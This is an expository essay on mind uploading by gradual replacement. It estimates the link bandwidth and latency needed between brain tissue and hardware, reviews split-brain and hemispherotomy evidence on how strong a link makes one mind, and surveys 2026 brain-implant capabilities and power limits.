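Suppose that a brain has N neurons, each sending signals through k connections, and that hardware has replaced a share f of them at random. Suppose also that the wiring is random, so that any neuron is equally likely to connect to any other. A connection crosses the boundary between tissue and hardware in two cases. Either the sender is biological and the receiver artificial, which has a probability of (1 − f)f, or the reverse, which has a probability of f(1 − f). The share of connections that cross is therefore

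2f(1 − f)

This is zero at the start, reaches one half when half the neurons are artificial, and returns to zero at the end.

Sending a separate message over every crossing connection would be wasteful. A neuron sends the same spike to all its targets, so the link could carry the spike once and let equipment on the far side distribute it. What matters then is how many neurons have at least one target across the boundary. All k targets of a biological neuron are also biological with a probability of (1 − f)ᵏ. If even one is artificial, the neuron's spikes must cross. The number of biological senders is therefore

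(1 − f)N[1 − (1 − f)ᵏ]

By the same reasoning, the number of artificial neurons that must send spikes into the tissue is

fN[1 − fᵏ]

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives 86 billion neurons for N. He also says that a simulation with 600 connections per neuron had five to ten times too few, which puts k between 3,000 and 6,000. With k at 5,000, the results are:

| Share replaced | Connections that cross | Biological senders | Artificial senders | Bits/s if each spike crosses once |
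|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 860 million | 430 million | 86,000 | 3.6 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86 billion | 34 billion | 8.6 million | 290 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 860 billion | 85 billion | 86 million | 730 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 215 trillion | 43 billion | 43 billion | 730 billion |
| 999 in 1,000 | 860 billion | 86 million | 85 billion | 730 billion |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When hardware has replaced only one neuron in 10,000, it must already receive signals from 34 billion biological neurons to stand in for 8.6 million. With 5,000 targets each, the remaining neurons have an average of 0.5 artificial targets, and about 39% have at least one. The number of senders would be 22 billion with k at 3,000 and 39 billion with k at 6,000.

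At the halfway point, sending a separate message for each connection between artificial and living neurons would take about 1,800 trillion bits/s, some 2,500 times as much as sending each spike once. That method still requires equipment to distribute the spikes, and it doesn't reduce the number of contacts with living cells. When one neuron in 10,000 is artificial, the 8.6 million artificial senders need about 43 billion of these contacts.

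The problem is much smaller for just one of Moravec's clumps. A hundred neurons with 5,000 inputs each have at most 500,000 senders, so their replacement needs about 4.3 million bits/s in and 850 bits/s out. If the hardware sits where the clump was, most of those signals travel only a short distance and no large cable is needed. The difficulty comes from replacing many scattered neurons at once with hardware outside the skull.

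Whether slow growth in bandwidth would slow the transition depends on whether the bottleneck is reading from the tissue or writing into it. With random wiring, reading capacity must reach over 99% of its maximum by the time one neuron in a thousand is artificial. After that, reading no longer limits the pace. The capacity needed for writing keeps growing, from 730 million bits/s at one in a thousand to about 365 billion at one half, because the number of artificial senders rises roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Slow growth in writing capacity could therefore still hold back the later stages, but anyone relying on it to do so would need to know that writing was the bottleneck.

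The non-random wiring of real brains lowers all these figures considerably. Rosen and Halgren estimate that fewer than 22% of the cortex's 11.5 billion pyramidal cells, its main long-distance senders, have an axon that leaves their own area, and that fewer than 11% have one that reaches beyond a neighbouring area. If surgeons replaced a whole area at once, most of its connections would run between artificial neurons without crossing the boundary. In the rat's CA3, each cell has about 12,000 inputs from other CA3 cells and about 4,000 from outside, so replacing all of CA3 would keep three-quarters of those inputs inside the hardware.

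An average cortical area has about 32 million pyramidal cells and, as calculated above, 13.5 million axons entering or leaving it. If 32 million replaced neurons were instead scattered at random through a randomly wired brain, more than 70 billion other neurons would have to send them signals. The order of replacement can therefore change the required rate by a factor of several thousand.

Replacing the cortex area by area also makes the required bandwidth grow more gradually. The formula 2f(1 − f) still applies if surgeons choose the areas at random, but only to the 2.43 billion axons between areas. The link would need about 115 million bits/s after one area is replaced, 3.7 billion after a tenth of them, and 10 billion after half. Replacing one hemisphere first would lower the halfway rate to 2.2 billion bits/s, the rate for the corpus callosum.

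These estimates have two weaknesses. When Rosen and Halgren repeated their analysis with another method of tracing fibres, they found only about a third as many axons between areas. The estimates also leave out structures beneath the cortex, but their fibres probably add little, because the structures that communicate with the cortex contain less than 1% as many neurons as it does.

Once no biological brain tissue is left, all the traffic between neurons is inside the computer, and the only remaining link is to the senses and muscles. For someone who kept a biological body, that link would carry tens of millions of bits per second, mostly from the eyes. The need for bandwidth therefore peaks partway through the transition and then falls. With scattered replacement, the fall comes very late. When only one neuron in 10,000 is still biological, those cells need input from 34 billion artificial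 ones, and the link must still carry 290 billion bits per second.

### How far away could the computer be?

Even a link with enough capacity fails if its signals arrive too late. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If T is the longest acceptable delay for a signal to go to the computer and come back, and p is the time the equipment takes to process it, both in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

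d = 200 × (T − p) / 2

Each millisecond left after processing therefore buys 100 kilometres.

Sen and colleagues say that devices for movement or speech must respond within about 50 milliseconds to feel natural, and ideally within 10. Mo and colleagues give 10 to 20 milliseconds as the usual target for hippocampal devices that must synchronize with the theta rhythm, a wave of activity that repeats four to eight times a second. At eight cycles a second, a 20-millisecond delay makes the response about a sixth of a cycle late.

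The limit for a hemisphere depends on how long signals normally take to cross the callosum. Measurements range from a few milliseconds to a few tens, depending on the method and the thickness of the fibres. The table assumes 10 milliseconds, a round number within that range. For neighbouring neurons it assumes 1 millisecond, about the length of a spike.

| Degree of coupling | Bits per second | Allowed delay, there and back | Greatest distance with no processing time |
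|---|---|---|---|
| Outside service | up to 50 each way | 200 ms or more | anywhere on Earth |
| One eye | about 10 million | 50 ms | 5,000 km |
| Module such as the hippocampus | about 115 million | 10 to 20 ms | 1,000 to 2,000 km |
| Hemisphere | about 2.2 billion | 20 ms (10 each way) | 2,000 km |
| Neurons, from whole areas to scattered cells | up to 10 billion or 730 billion | 1 ms | 100 km |

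The hemisphere row assumes that the computer acts as the other hemisphere, so each message travels only one way. Moravec's cable initially carries messages from one biological hemisphere to the other, so each message must go out and back within 10 milliseconds. That halves the distance to 1,000 kilometres. If the true crossing time were 3 milliseconds, the distances would be 600 kilometres for one-way messages and 300 kilometres for messages that go out and back.

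Processing uses up much of the allowed delay. *SONIC*'s delay of 11 milliseconds would leave 39 of the 50 milliseconds available for an artificial eye, enough for a distance of 3,900 kilometres. In a hippocampal loop of 20 milliseconds, it would leave 9 milliseconds, enough for 900 kilometres, and in a loop of 10 milliseconds it would leave none. Real networks also use indirect routes and delay data at each switch, so practical distances would be much shorter than those in the table.

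Sen and colleagues therefore use the implant and a hub worn on the body for a fast loop of 10 milliseconds or less, and a phone and the cloud for heavier tasks that can wait. Under this arrangement, a distant data centre could retrain a model of someone's hippocampus, but the model would run on or near the person.

Irregular delays may be worse than long ones. If a network delivered spikes with random timing errors of around 100 milliseconds, each fibre would carry only about 2.9 bits/s instead of 8.5, even if every spike arrived.

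### What a link that carries only spikes would leave out

Neurons also affect one another through chemicals that spread more widely than the signal at a single synapse. Mo and colleagues describe how dopamine influences how hippocampal connections strengthen within about 200 milliseconds of an event, and how acetylcholine helps switch the hippocampus between taking in new memories and consolidating old ones. An artificial hippocampus that received every spike but no information about these chemicals might process its inputs correctly but store the wrong things, or store them at the wrong time.

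Sensing and supplying the chemicals would be a bigger obstacle than the extra data. A device that measured ten chemicals in every cubic millimetre of a 1.2-litre brain, five times a second, with 8 bits per reading, would produce 480 million bits/s, less than a quarter of the estimate for the callosum. But it would need chemical sensors and a supply of each chemical throughout the remaining tissue, because a spike detector cannot measure dopamine and an electrode cannot release it.

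Another omission is the electric field that many neurons produce together, which can slightly shift the timing of spikes in nearby cells, even where no synapse connects them. Removing a patch of tissue removes its contribution to the field. Sen and colleagues describe recordings of slow voltage changes at 1 to 500 cycles a second, which would take about 1,000 samples a second to capture. At 10 bits per sample and one site per cubic millimetre, that comes to 12 billion bits/s for the whole brain, without allowing for neighbouring sites recording much the same thing. It is unclear how much losing the field would affect a person. If its effect on spike timing is usually small, a crude copy might be enough, or no copy might be needed.

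Brains also keep changing their wiring. Schons lists these changes, along with hormones and some non-neuronal cells, among the things any viable emulation must model. Recording a new connection takes little data, since 37 bits can identify one neuron among 86 billion. Making the connection is harder when it joins living tissue to hardware. A biological neuron cannot grow a synapse onto a program, so the equipment would have to detect when a connection should form and create an equivalent. Without this, a hybrid brain might work well at first but gradually lose its ability to learn across the boundary between tissue and hardware.

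All of these are possible losses of function, which someone could in principle measure and perhaps correct. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises the further possibility that experience itself depends on neurons being living cells. If so, adding more signals to the link might not be enough.

### What compression could save

The possible savings depend on which data rate one means. Raw recordings contain a lot of noise that can be removed. Schons calculates that recording every neuron in a human brain would produce 17.2 trillion data points a second, or 200 per neuron. Even at one bit per data point, that is over 20 times the 730 billion bits/s estimated above for the information in the spikes.

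Compression that preserves the recording exactly, including noise, can reduce the data by less than a factor of ten, according to an analysis cited by Sen and colleagues. Methods that discard information can reduce it by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They often keep only the times of spikes, and lose the shapes of the spikes, the small voltage changes below the firing threshold, and the rhythms shared between regions. This loss may not matter for controlling a cursor, but it might for replacing tissue, because the neighbouring tissue could use some of the discarded information.

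The figures in the ladder already exclude noise and predictable patterns within each fibre, so further savings would have to come from removing overlap between fibres, which might cut the callosal figure tenfold. In Moravec's fiction, emails accompanying the invented paper by Wyckoff and colleagues include an engineer's proposal to grow a small patch of living cortex that would compress the callosum's traffic before it reached a chip. The proposed 99% saving in external communication would cut 2.2 billion bits/s to 22 million, but no measurement supports the 99%.

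Prediction could reduce the required data rate more than any other method. If the computer had a good model of the biological tissue, the link would need to carry only the tissue's departures from what the model predicted. If the model correctly predicted nearly everything, the link would need very little bandwidth. But the computer would then mostly be responding to its own predictions, and if it treated missing data as a sign that the tissue was behaving as predicted, the tissue could stop signaling without the computer changing what it did. This kind of compression would need a separate signal to confirm that the tissue was still working, or it could hide the losses that a gradual transition is supposed to reveal.

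## How strong a link makes two systems one mind?

Two people talking on the telephone remain two people, but the hemispheres of a healthy brain, which exchange information over the 200 million or more fibres of the corpus callosum, make one person. If a link between a brain and external hardware gradually widened from something like a phone line to something like a callosum, the two might at some point become one mind. The hybrid stages of a transition would begin at that point. If a fairly weak link is enough, brain and hardware would think as one person early on, with years left to notice anything going wrong. If the link must be as wide as the callosum, the hardware would remain a tool for most of the transition, and the person would have little time to find out what thinking partly in hardware is like before they began to lose the biological brain.

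Most of the evidence comes from the reverse process, cutting links inside a single brain.

### Cutting the callosum

Callosal surgery for epilepsy began in the early 1940s. Patients seemed almost unchanged in daily life, as in Moravec's account, and Christof Koch, in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, adds that they kept their IQ and reported no gap in what they saw. (This Koch is a neuroscientist who works on consciousness, not the one who measured the retina.)

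Deficits like the left hand's failed search for the brush appeared when Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga sent information to one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left one can speak. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog" while the left hand draws a fire, and neither hemisphere combines the words into "hot dog". *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a patient who cannot name a comb held in the left hand, but will run it through their hair if told to use it.

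Christof Koch concludes that such patients have two conscious minds in one skull. He describes a filmed interview in which the neurologist Victor Mark asked a patient how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand pushed them down. After several more tries she raised three fingers on one hand and one on the other, and eventually burst into tears.

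Yair Pinto and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). Their two patients could not compare things shown on opposite sides, but they could report something on either side with either hand. That should be impossible if a separate mind controls each hand and sees only half the scene. In *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023), the group argues that the split affects automatic processes but leaves conscious ones unified.

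Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz think cross-cueing could explain this. One hemisphere does something that the other can see or feel, so the information travels through the body and not the brain. For example, the right hemisphere might turn the eyes towards an object, and the left might notice the movement. Pointing out one of four locations takes only 2 bits, so a very low-bandwidth channel could make two minds look like one in a simple test. The two-minds reading also has a gap. Picking out the correct object shows that the right hemisphere can recognise things, but it might do so without experiencing anything.

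Bekir and colleagues tested three new patients with complete cuts (NR, TJ and LJ) and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of callosum. Some tasks stayed within one hemisphere, and others required information to cross:

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a touch with the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locating a touch with the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
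| Naming an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Counting fingers shown on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | no result |
| Counting fingers shown on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | no result |

The touch results are the most convincing, especially TJ's, because she did so many trials. The naming results are much weaker, because NR's three out of five counts as a failure and BT's four out of five as a success, a difference of one object. NR also copied block patterns perfectly and followed spoken commands almost perfectly with both hands, perhaps because of practice in rehabilitation or because both of his hemispheres already had those skills. Bekir and colleagues think their results support cross-cueing in Pinto's patients, but they didn't test those patients, and people may differ in how much a complete cut divides them.

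TJ's comments suggest that people may not recognize what they have lost. When she held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand when the same hand gave the answer. When her right hand failed to arrange some blocks, she said something was wrong with her vision, but her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly. Her speech came from a hemisphere that lacked the relevant information and offered an explanation anyway. A person in a hybrid stage could have the same problem if speech depended on only one side of the link.

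### One centimetre of fibres

BT's surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving a strip at the very back. These fibres normally connect visual areas, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the rest. BT passed them all, including the block patterns and spoken commands.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), studied a slightly larger group. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, they compared four patients with complete cuts, one with about 62% of the callosum left, and BT, with about 10% left, against scans of 100 healthy adults. The team scanned the patients at rest and measured which brain areas rose and fell in activity together. Coordination between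 the hemispheres fell dramatically in the four complete cases, but in both partial cases it looked nearly the same as in healthy people.

BT's remaining strip of callosum could carry roughly 220 million bits/s, counting both directions. Rosen and Halgren estimated that the whole callosum has 260 million fibres, so a tenth of it would have 26 million, each carrying 8.5 bits/s. This assumes that fibres are equally dense throughout. BT may have needed only some of this capacity, so the minimum could be lower. If a tenth of the callosum is enough, a growing link would reach the required capacity 3.3 doublings sooner than if it had to match the whole. If capacity doubled every three years, an arbitrary pace, shared thinking would start about a decade sooner.

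It's less clear that fibre count made the difference. Bekir and colleagues suggest a threshold, because an earlier patient, JKN, may have had a smaller strip and did show some disconnection. But JKN's tests probably took place within a year of surgery, and BT's began almost six years after his. Other patients with only the rear fibres left also had selective deficits when researchers tested them two to six months after surgery. BT may have had the same deficits at first and lost them as his brain rerouted signals. Michael Miller, a senior author of both studies, told Fernandez that the reorganisation probably happens in the first year, and his team has begun following patients over time to check.

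People born without a corpus callosum often show no disconnection syndrome, which makes the fibre count look even less important. Their brains probably developed other routes from the start. A brain with enough time may therefore manage with a poor link, which is encouraging for a slow transition.

Miller goes further, saying BT "could be direct evidence" that unified consciousness needs only a critical section at the back of the brain. That is a large inference from tests of behaviour, because two minds exchanging 220 million bits/s could also name objects in either hand. Masataka Watanabe proposes joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one to try to get past this problem. Bekir and colleagues more cautiously claim only "functional unity", which they define as the absence of a disconnection syndrome.

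The scans have a related weakness, because activity in two brain areas can rise and fall together without the areas exchanging anything, as two strangers laugh at the same moments of a film. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the same team notes that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated after a complete cut. They have since scanned patients watching films to see how far shared input can make severed hemispheres look connected. However, all of the patients in Bekir's study kept their deeper connections, and only BT passed the crossed tests consistently. In simulations described in another abstract for the society (2025), deeper connections likewise could not support widespread coordination between hemispheres. BT's strip was probably responsible for most of the coordination between his hemispheres, whatever its effect on his experience.

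### Cortex with no link at all

Hemispherotomy is a more drastic operation for epilepsy. The surgeon disconnects much of the cortex, sometimes a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain, the senses and the muscles, but leaves it in place and alive. If each hemisphere can support a mind, the operation might leave a mind in the disconnected hemisphere with no way to communicate.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025) gives some evidence against this. The study recorded electrical brain activity in 10 awake children before and after surgery. Afterwards, the isolated cortex produced strong waves of fewer than two cycles a second. The study also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves drops at higher frequencies and tracks consciousness in other patients. In the isolated cortex, it fell to values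 typical of deep anaesthesia, while on the other side of the brain it matched normal wakefulness. An earlier study, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), reported the findings given in its title.

However, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) found continued activity in a network of areas usually associated with rest and inward thought. That doesn't show that the hemisphere is daydreaming, since a network can stay active without anyone experiencing anything. But the evidence for the spectral exponent as a marker of consciousness comes from whole brains, often in people who could later say whether they had been conscious, which an isolated hemisphere can't do.

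A split-brain patient's hemispheres, by contrast, both stay awake. They have lost most of their connection to each other but keep their senses and their connections to the brain stem and thalamus, the deep structures that keep the cortex aroused. Christof Koch notes that damage no bigger than a sugar cube on each side of the thalamus can end consciousness, probably permanently. The hemispherotomy results fit this well and suggest that cortex needs more than information from its neighbours to stay conscious. If the arousal systems had failed, a wide link into living cortex might therefore connect the hardware to tissue that was effectively asleep. The same applies to any old cortex that a person kept alive as a fallback.

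### What theories predict as a link grows

In a thought experiment by Christof Koch, surgeons reverse split-brain surgery by connecting two people's brains, adding fibres one by one. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2025), Koch said that at first he would still be himself but would also see what the other person saw, as in augmented reality. Past a certain number of fibres, a single mind with four hemispheres and two mouths would abruptly replace both people. In his 2019 book, quoted by GeekWire, Koch describes this change as the death of both people.

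The prediction comes from integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, which measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is how much a system affects its own future as a whole, beyond what its parts would do separately. Where systems overlap, the theory counts only the one with the highest Φ as conscious, which makes the merger sudden. Suppose one brain has a Φ of 100 and the other 90 (invented numbers, since nobody can calculate Φ for a brain). As the link grows, the Φ of the linked pair rises smoothly, and the two minds become one when it passes 100. A few extra fibres could be enough to cause this, and neither person's behaviour would have to change suddenly.

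Tononi and Koch make the same prediction for cutting in *Consciousness* (2014). If the traffic across the callosum fell step by step, one experience would suddenly become two after a minimal change. In the simplified model of Tononi's earlier *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), cutting the callosum left two strong systems and a third, very weak one that spanned both hemispheres through their shared deeper inputs. The sharp threshold therefore depends on the later rule that only the maximum counts. BT's case fits equally well with a threshold somewhere below a tenth of the callosum and with unity that comes in degrees. Fernandez reports that Miller's team still wants to find out, among other things, whether unified consciousness is all-or-nothing.

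In the Mind Matters conversation, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor replied that Koch's experiment already existed in nature, in the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and Egnor argues there for an immaterial mind. The twins were born in Canada in 2006, and scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami. Their family, doctors and visiting journalists have described one twin seeing what is in front of the other's eyes or reacting to what the other tastes. These reports may well be true, but they are anecdotes, and there seems to be no published, controlled study of what crosses the bridge. By all accounts the twins are two people with separate personalities.

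If the accounts are accurate, the twins resemble the early stage of Koch's story, in which each person keeps their own mind and gains some of the other's sensations. They would be evidence against his theory only if their bridge was wide enough for the theory to predict a merger, and nobody knows how wide the bridge is or how wide it would need to be. The twins do suggest that sharing sensations, even from birth, doesn't by itself turn two people into one.

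If integrated information theory is right, linking a brain to an ordinary data centre might never produce a merged mind, whatever the bandwidth. In organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Koch says that digital machines as we now build them will never be conscious, even if they simulate a brain perfectly, because consciousness depends on the physical wiring and not the program. He compares such a link to having a search engine in your head, though he allows that chips wired more like neurons could be different. Nor does having more components guarantee consciousness. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives the example of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about four times as many neurons as the system that supports consciousness. Its small zones work largely independently, so according to the theory they cannot form a large conscious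 whole.

This depends on integrated information theory, which many researchers reject. In 2023, 124 of them signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. Koch told Nautilus that 14 laboratories had worked together to test it against its main rival, global workspace theory, with both sides agreeing on the predictions in advance. The results contradicted some of the predictions that each theory made.

Global workspace theory identifies consciousness with a kind of broadcast. Many specialised processes run unconsciously and compete, and whatever wins becomes available to all the others for speech, memory and planning. Two systems would share a mind if a single competition selected the contents broadcast to both. A telephone call also delivers contents to another person's workspace, but it doesn't seem to meet this condition, because the listener can ignore the voice and think about something else.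 The link would have to let each system quickly influence what wins in the other. Sharing the winning contents might take much less capacity than the corpus callosum has, because most of the traffic in a brain is never broadcast. A partial link might unite two systems for some contents and not others.

According to recurrent accounts, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, experience occurs in local loops, where later stages of sensory processing send signals back to earlier ones. Each hemisphere could then have experiences without any link, and a link would join those experiences only where loops ran across it. BT is a difficult case for this view because he could match touches between his hands even though most of the direct fibres between his two touch areas are gone. A defender could reply that the information crosses while the experiences of touch stay separate, and no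 existing test could show whether this is true.

### An outside cortex

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, give the most detailed proposal for gradually linking hardware to a brain until it becomes part of the person. They call the hardware an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works with the cortex as closely as parts of the cortex work with one another. They also discuss connecting people's brains directly, which they describe, as Koch does, as a split-brain operation in reverse, but they don't assume that anyone dies. The merged mind might feel like both of the original people, since it would remember being each of them. Cutting the connection would probably leave two minds again, neither with access to what the other knew.

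Sotala and Valpola's case for the exocortex starts from the flexibility of the cortex. People who wear a display that turns camera images into patterns on the tongue first feel a tickle and later something like seeing. Sotala and Valpola infer that most areas of cortex run versions of one general algorithm and differ mainly in what they have learned to process. If so, hardware running a similar algorithm could exchange signals with any of those areas.

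The exocortex would become part of the mind through biased competition. Each area of cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas help decide which one wins. If neighbouring areas all favour "face", they reinforce one another until much of the cortex is processing the same face. The exocortex would join this process once it had enough connections with the cortex for each to change which interpretation wins in the other. Both sides would first have to learn what the other's signals mean, which would take at least days and more likely months or years. The exocortex would then take over from the ageing cortex, much as in Moravec's callosal route, although brain regions outside the cortex would need separate replacements.

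Sotala and Valpola put the number of connections at about the same order of magnitude as the callosum's, "probably at least millions". That leaves a roughly hundredfold range, from 17 million bits/s for 2 million connections to the middle estimate for the whole callosum. BT's case, which came 13 years later, suggests that the middle of the range can be enough. The deficits in patients tested soon after surgery fit the idea that a brain needs months or years to learn to use a narrow link.

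But BT's hemispheres had 22 years to adapt to each other's signals before his operation. An exocortex would never have been part of the person, so it and the brain would have to adapt to each other from scratch. In the closest experiment Sotala and Valpola cite, rats with electrodes in two areas of cortex learned to adjust the output of their motor cortex using feedback delivered to their visual cortex. The rats learned through an artificial loop, but at a tiny fraction of the scale of an exocortex link.

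The evidence for the takeover is weaker. Sotala and Valpola point out that memories first form in the hippocampus and gradually become established in the cortex without people noticing, and that brains can compensate for a slow loss of cortex. But in both cases, functions move between living parts of one brain. The hemispherotomy results also suggest a requirement that the proposal mostly doesn't address. A living cortex that has lost its arousal systems seems to fall into something like deep sleep, so an artificial cortex built to behave like it might need a substitute for those systems.

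They also expect that an exocortex "would not feel like anything in particular", because people have no sense of where in the brain their thinking happens. This weakens the argument from time to notice, even though it makes the transition sound comfortable. Someone whose thinking was moving into hardware could not tell by introspection how much had moved, or even whether the hybrid stage had begun, and would need an instrument to find out.

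Sotala and Valpola say they make no claim about why brain processes come with experience. Their conditions describe when an exocortex would share a person's attention, memory and decisions. If integrated information theory is right, an exocortex running on ordinary chips could meet every condition and still have no experience. The hybrid stage would then begin early in terms of behaviour, but the person's experience would never extend beyond the biological part.

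## How fast are brain interfaces growing, and would partial coupling last long?

BT, the patient whose hemispheres worked together through a centimetre of corpus callosum, had roughly 26 million fibres left, while the leading implants in patients have about a thousand electrodes. How long partial coupling would last depends on how quickly engineers close that gap and whether another route to emulation succeeds first. The calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

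### Reading from the brain in late 2026

Neuralink has implanted more people than any other company that makes high-channel devices for use inside the cortex. It had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by 25 November, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). US regulators had just approved its first pivotal trial, a later-stage study of whether the device works and is safe. The implant is still the N1, with the same 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 threads.

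Neuralink's users have become faster on the same design of implant. The cursor record stood at 4.61 bits/s in March 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, and reached 8.0 later that year. In October 2026 the company claimed 11.32, about two and a half times the March 2024 record. A Kannada-language report by ETV Bharat (2026) quotes the announcement and notes that nobody has independently checked the company's comparison with able-bodied people. Neuralink had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of use, which also cut calibration for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Most of the gain in speed probably came from software, better surgery and practice.

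A cursor record also overstates how fast someone can write. Some Neuralink participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. That is about 3.3 bits/s, using Zheng and Meister's figure of about 1 bit per character of English. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a person with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute in a separate academic trial, with 1.6% of words wrong. That is about 1.8 bits/s. Cursor tests give higher scores because the targets appear at random, while English is easy to predict.

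Paradromics implanted its first long-term human participant in June 2026. She is a Michigan woman in her 60s whose motor neuron disease has badly affected her speech. By September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone through a synthesized voice, according to Paradromics (2026). The company quotes two statements that the system decoded without a mistake, but gives no overall speed or error rate, so it's hard to compare her results with those of other participants.

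Paradromics' best-known figure, 200 bits/s, still comes from sheep. *Think Fast* presents it as 10 to 20 times the rates in Neuralink's trials, but this compares a neural information rate with a usable rate. In the accompanying demonstration, text appears at the pace of a skilled reader, but the experimenters supplied that text by encoding each letter as five tones and playing them to the sheep. The result is better evidence of durability than of usable speed, since a conference poster by Paradromics (2026) dates the measurements to nine or ten months after surgery.

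A newer chip called BISC has 65,536 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 of them at once, according to the review of wireless implants by Sen and colleagues. Its advantages over the N1 are therefore its choice of recording sites and its data transmission. The review groups BISC with devices that penetrate the cortex, but the chip lies on the surface of the cortex, beneath the brain's outer membrane.

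| Device | Position | Channels | Device data rate, bits/s | Usable rate in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | in the cortex | 1,024 | about 200 million recorded, 1 million sent out | 11.32 bits/s with a cursor (company claim) |
| Paradromics Connexus | in the cortex | 421 | up to about a billion, perhaps for an earlier version with 1,600 wires | live speech, no rate given |
| Utah array | in the cortex | 96 to 192 | a few million | 22 words a minute |
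| BISC | on the cortex | 1,024 of 65,536 at once | 108 million | none |
| Precision Layer 7-T | on the cortex | 1,024 to 4,096 | tens of millions | none given |
| Synchron Switch | in a blood vessel | 16 | tens of thousands | about 1 to 2 bits/s, by Paradromics's comparison |

Most of the hardware figures come from Sen and colleagues, who are inconsistent in places. They give the N1's raw rate as 200 million bits/s in the text but 2 to 25 million bits/s in a table. The larger figure agrees with the number of electrodes and the sampling rate.

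### Writing into the brain

Devices that write to the nervous system are common but have few channels. Companies have shipped more than 100,000 cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through 12 to 22 contacts. Stimulators for Parkinson's disease usually have four or eight contacts per lead. CorTec's Brain Interchange, which both records and stimulates, has 32 channels and entered its first human trial in 2025. On 3 December 2026, Elon Musk said the first human implant of Neuralink's Blindsight was coming soon, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026). Blindsight turns camera images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex, which should make a blind person see spots of light.

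The main difficulty is aiming the current at particular neurons. Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009), in *Direct Activation of Sparse, Distributed Populations of Cortical Neurons by Electrical Microstimulation*, passed small currents through an electrode in the cortex of mice and cats and watched which cells became active. The current excited scattered cells, some millimetres away, rather than a small ball of neurons around the tip, because it triggered axons that ran past the tip. Moving the electrode a few hundredths of a millimetre changed which cells responded, and a stronger current mostly recruited more cells within the same region.

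A recording electrode picks up several neurons at once, but software can often separate them afterwards by the shapes of their spikes. When a stimulating electrode excites an unknown scattering of neurons, the effect can't be sorted out afterwards. A replacement for tissue would have to send particular spikes to particular cells, which such an electrode can't do at any data rate. Doubling the number of electrodes may therefore add much less than twice the control.

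Stimulation also needs more power at each site, because the device must push charge into tissue and then draw it back out to avoid damage. Sen and colleagues explain that engineers have therefore designed stimulators to deliver power efficiently, with little attention to data rate. Patients benefit from a few well-placed contacts, so companies have had less commercial pressure to build devices with thousands.

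### Heat, energy and damage

Brain tissue tolerates about 1 °C of sustained warming. Sen and colleagues estimate that this limits an implant of a few cubic centimetres to about 70 milliwatts. They halve that figure for safety and allot roughly a third of the result, about 10 milliwatts, to the radio. The amplifiers, converters and processors use the rest.

The highest data rate is the available power divided by the energy needed to send each bit. An ordinary Bluetooth link like the N1's uses about 10 nanojoules per bit, so 10 milliwatts can send 1 million bits/s. Sen and colleagues consider an implant with 10,000 channels, each sampled 4,000 times a second at 12 bits, which would produce 480 million bits/s. With the same 10 milliwatts, it could use only 21 picojoules per bit, about a five-hundredth of what Bluetooth uses. The researchers recommend staying below 10 picojoules per bit, which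 leaves a margin.

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues examined what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain with millisecond timing. They found that every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude. They also concluded that radio has a severe trade-off between power and data rate.

Engineers have since improved that trade-off by using a wider range of frequencies. If a link uses a range of B hertz, and its signal is S/N times as strong as the noise, its capacity in bits per second is

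C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

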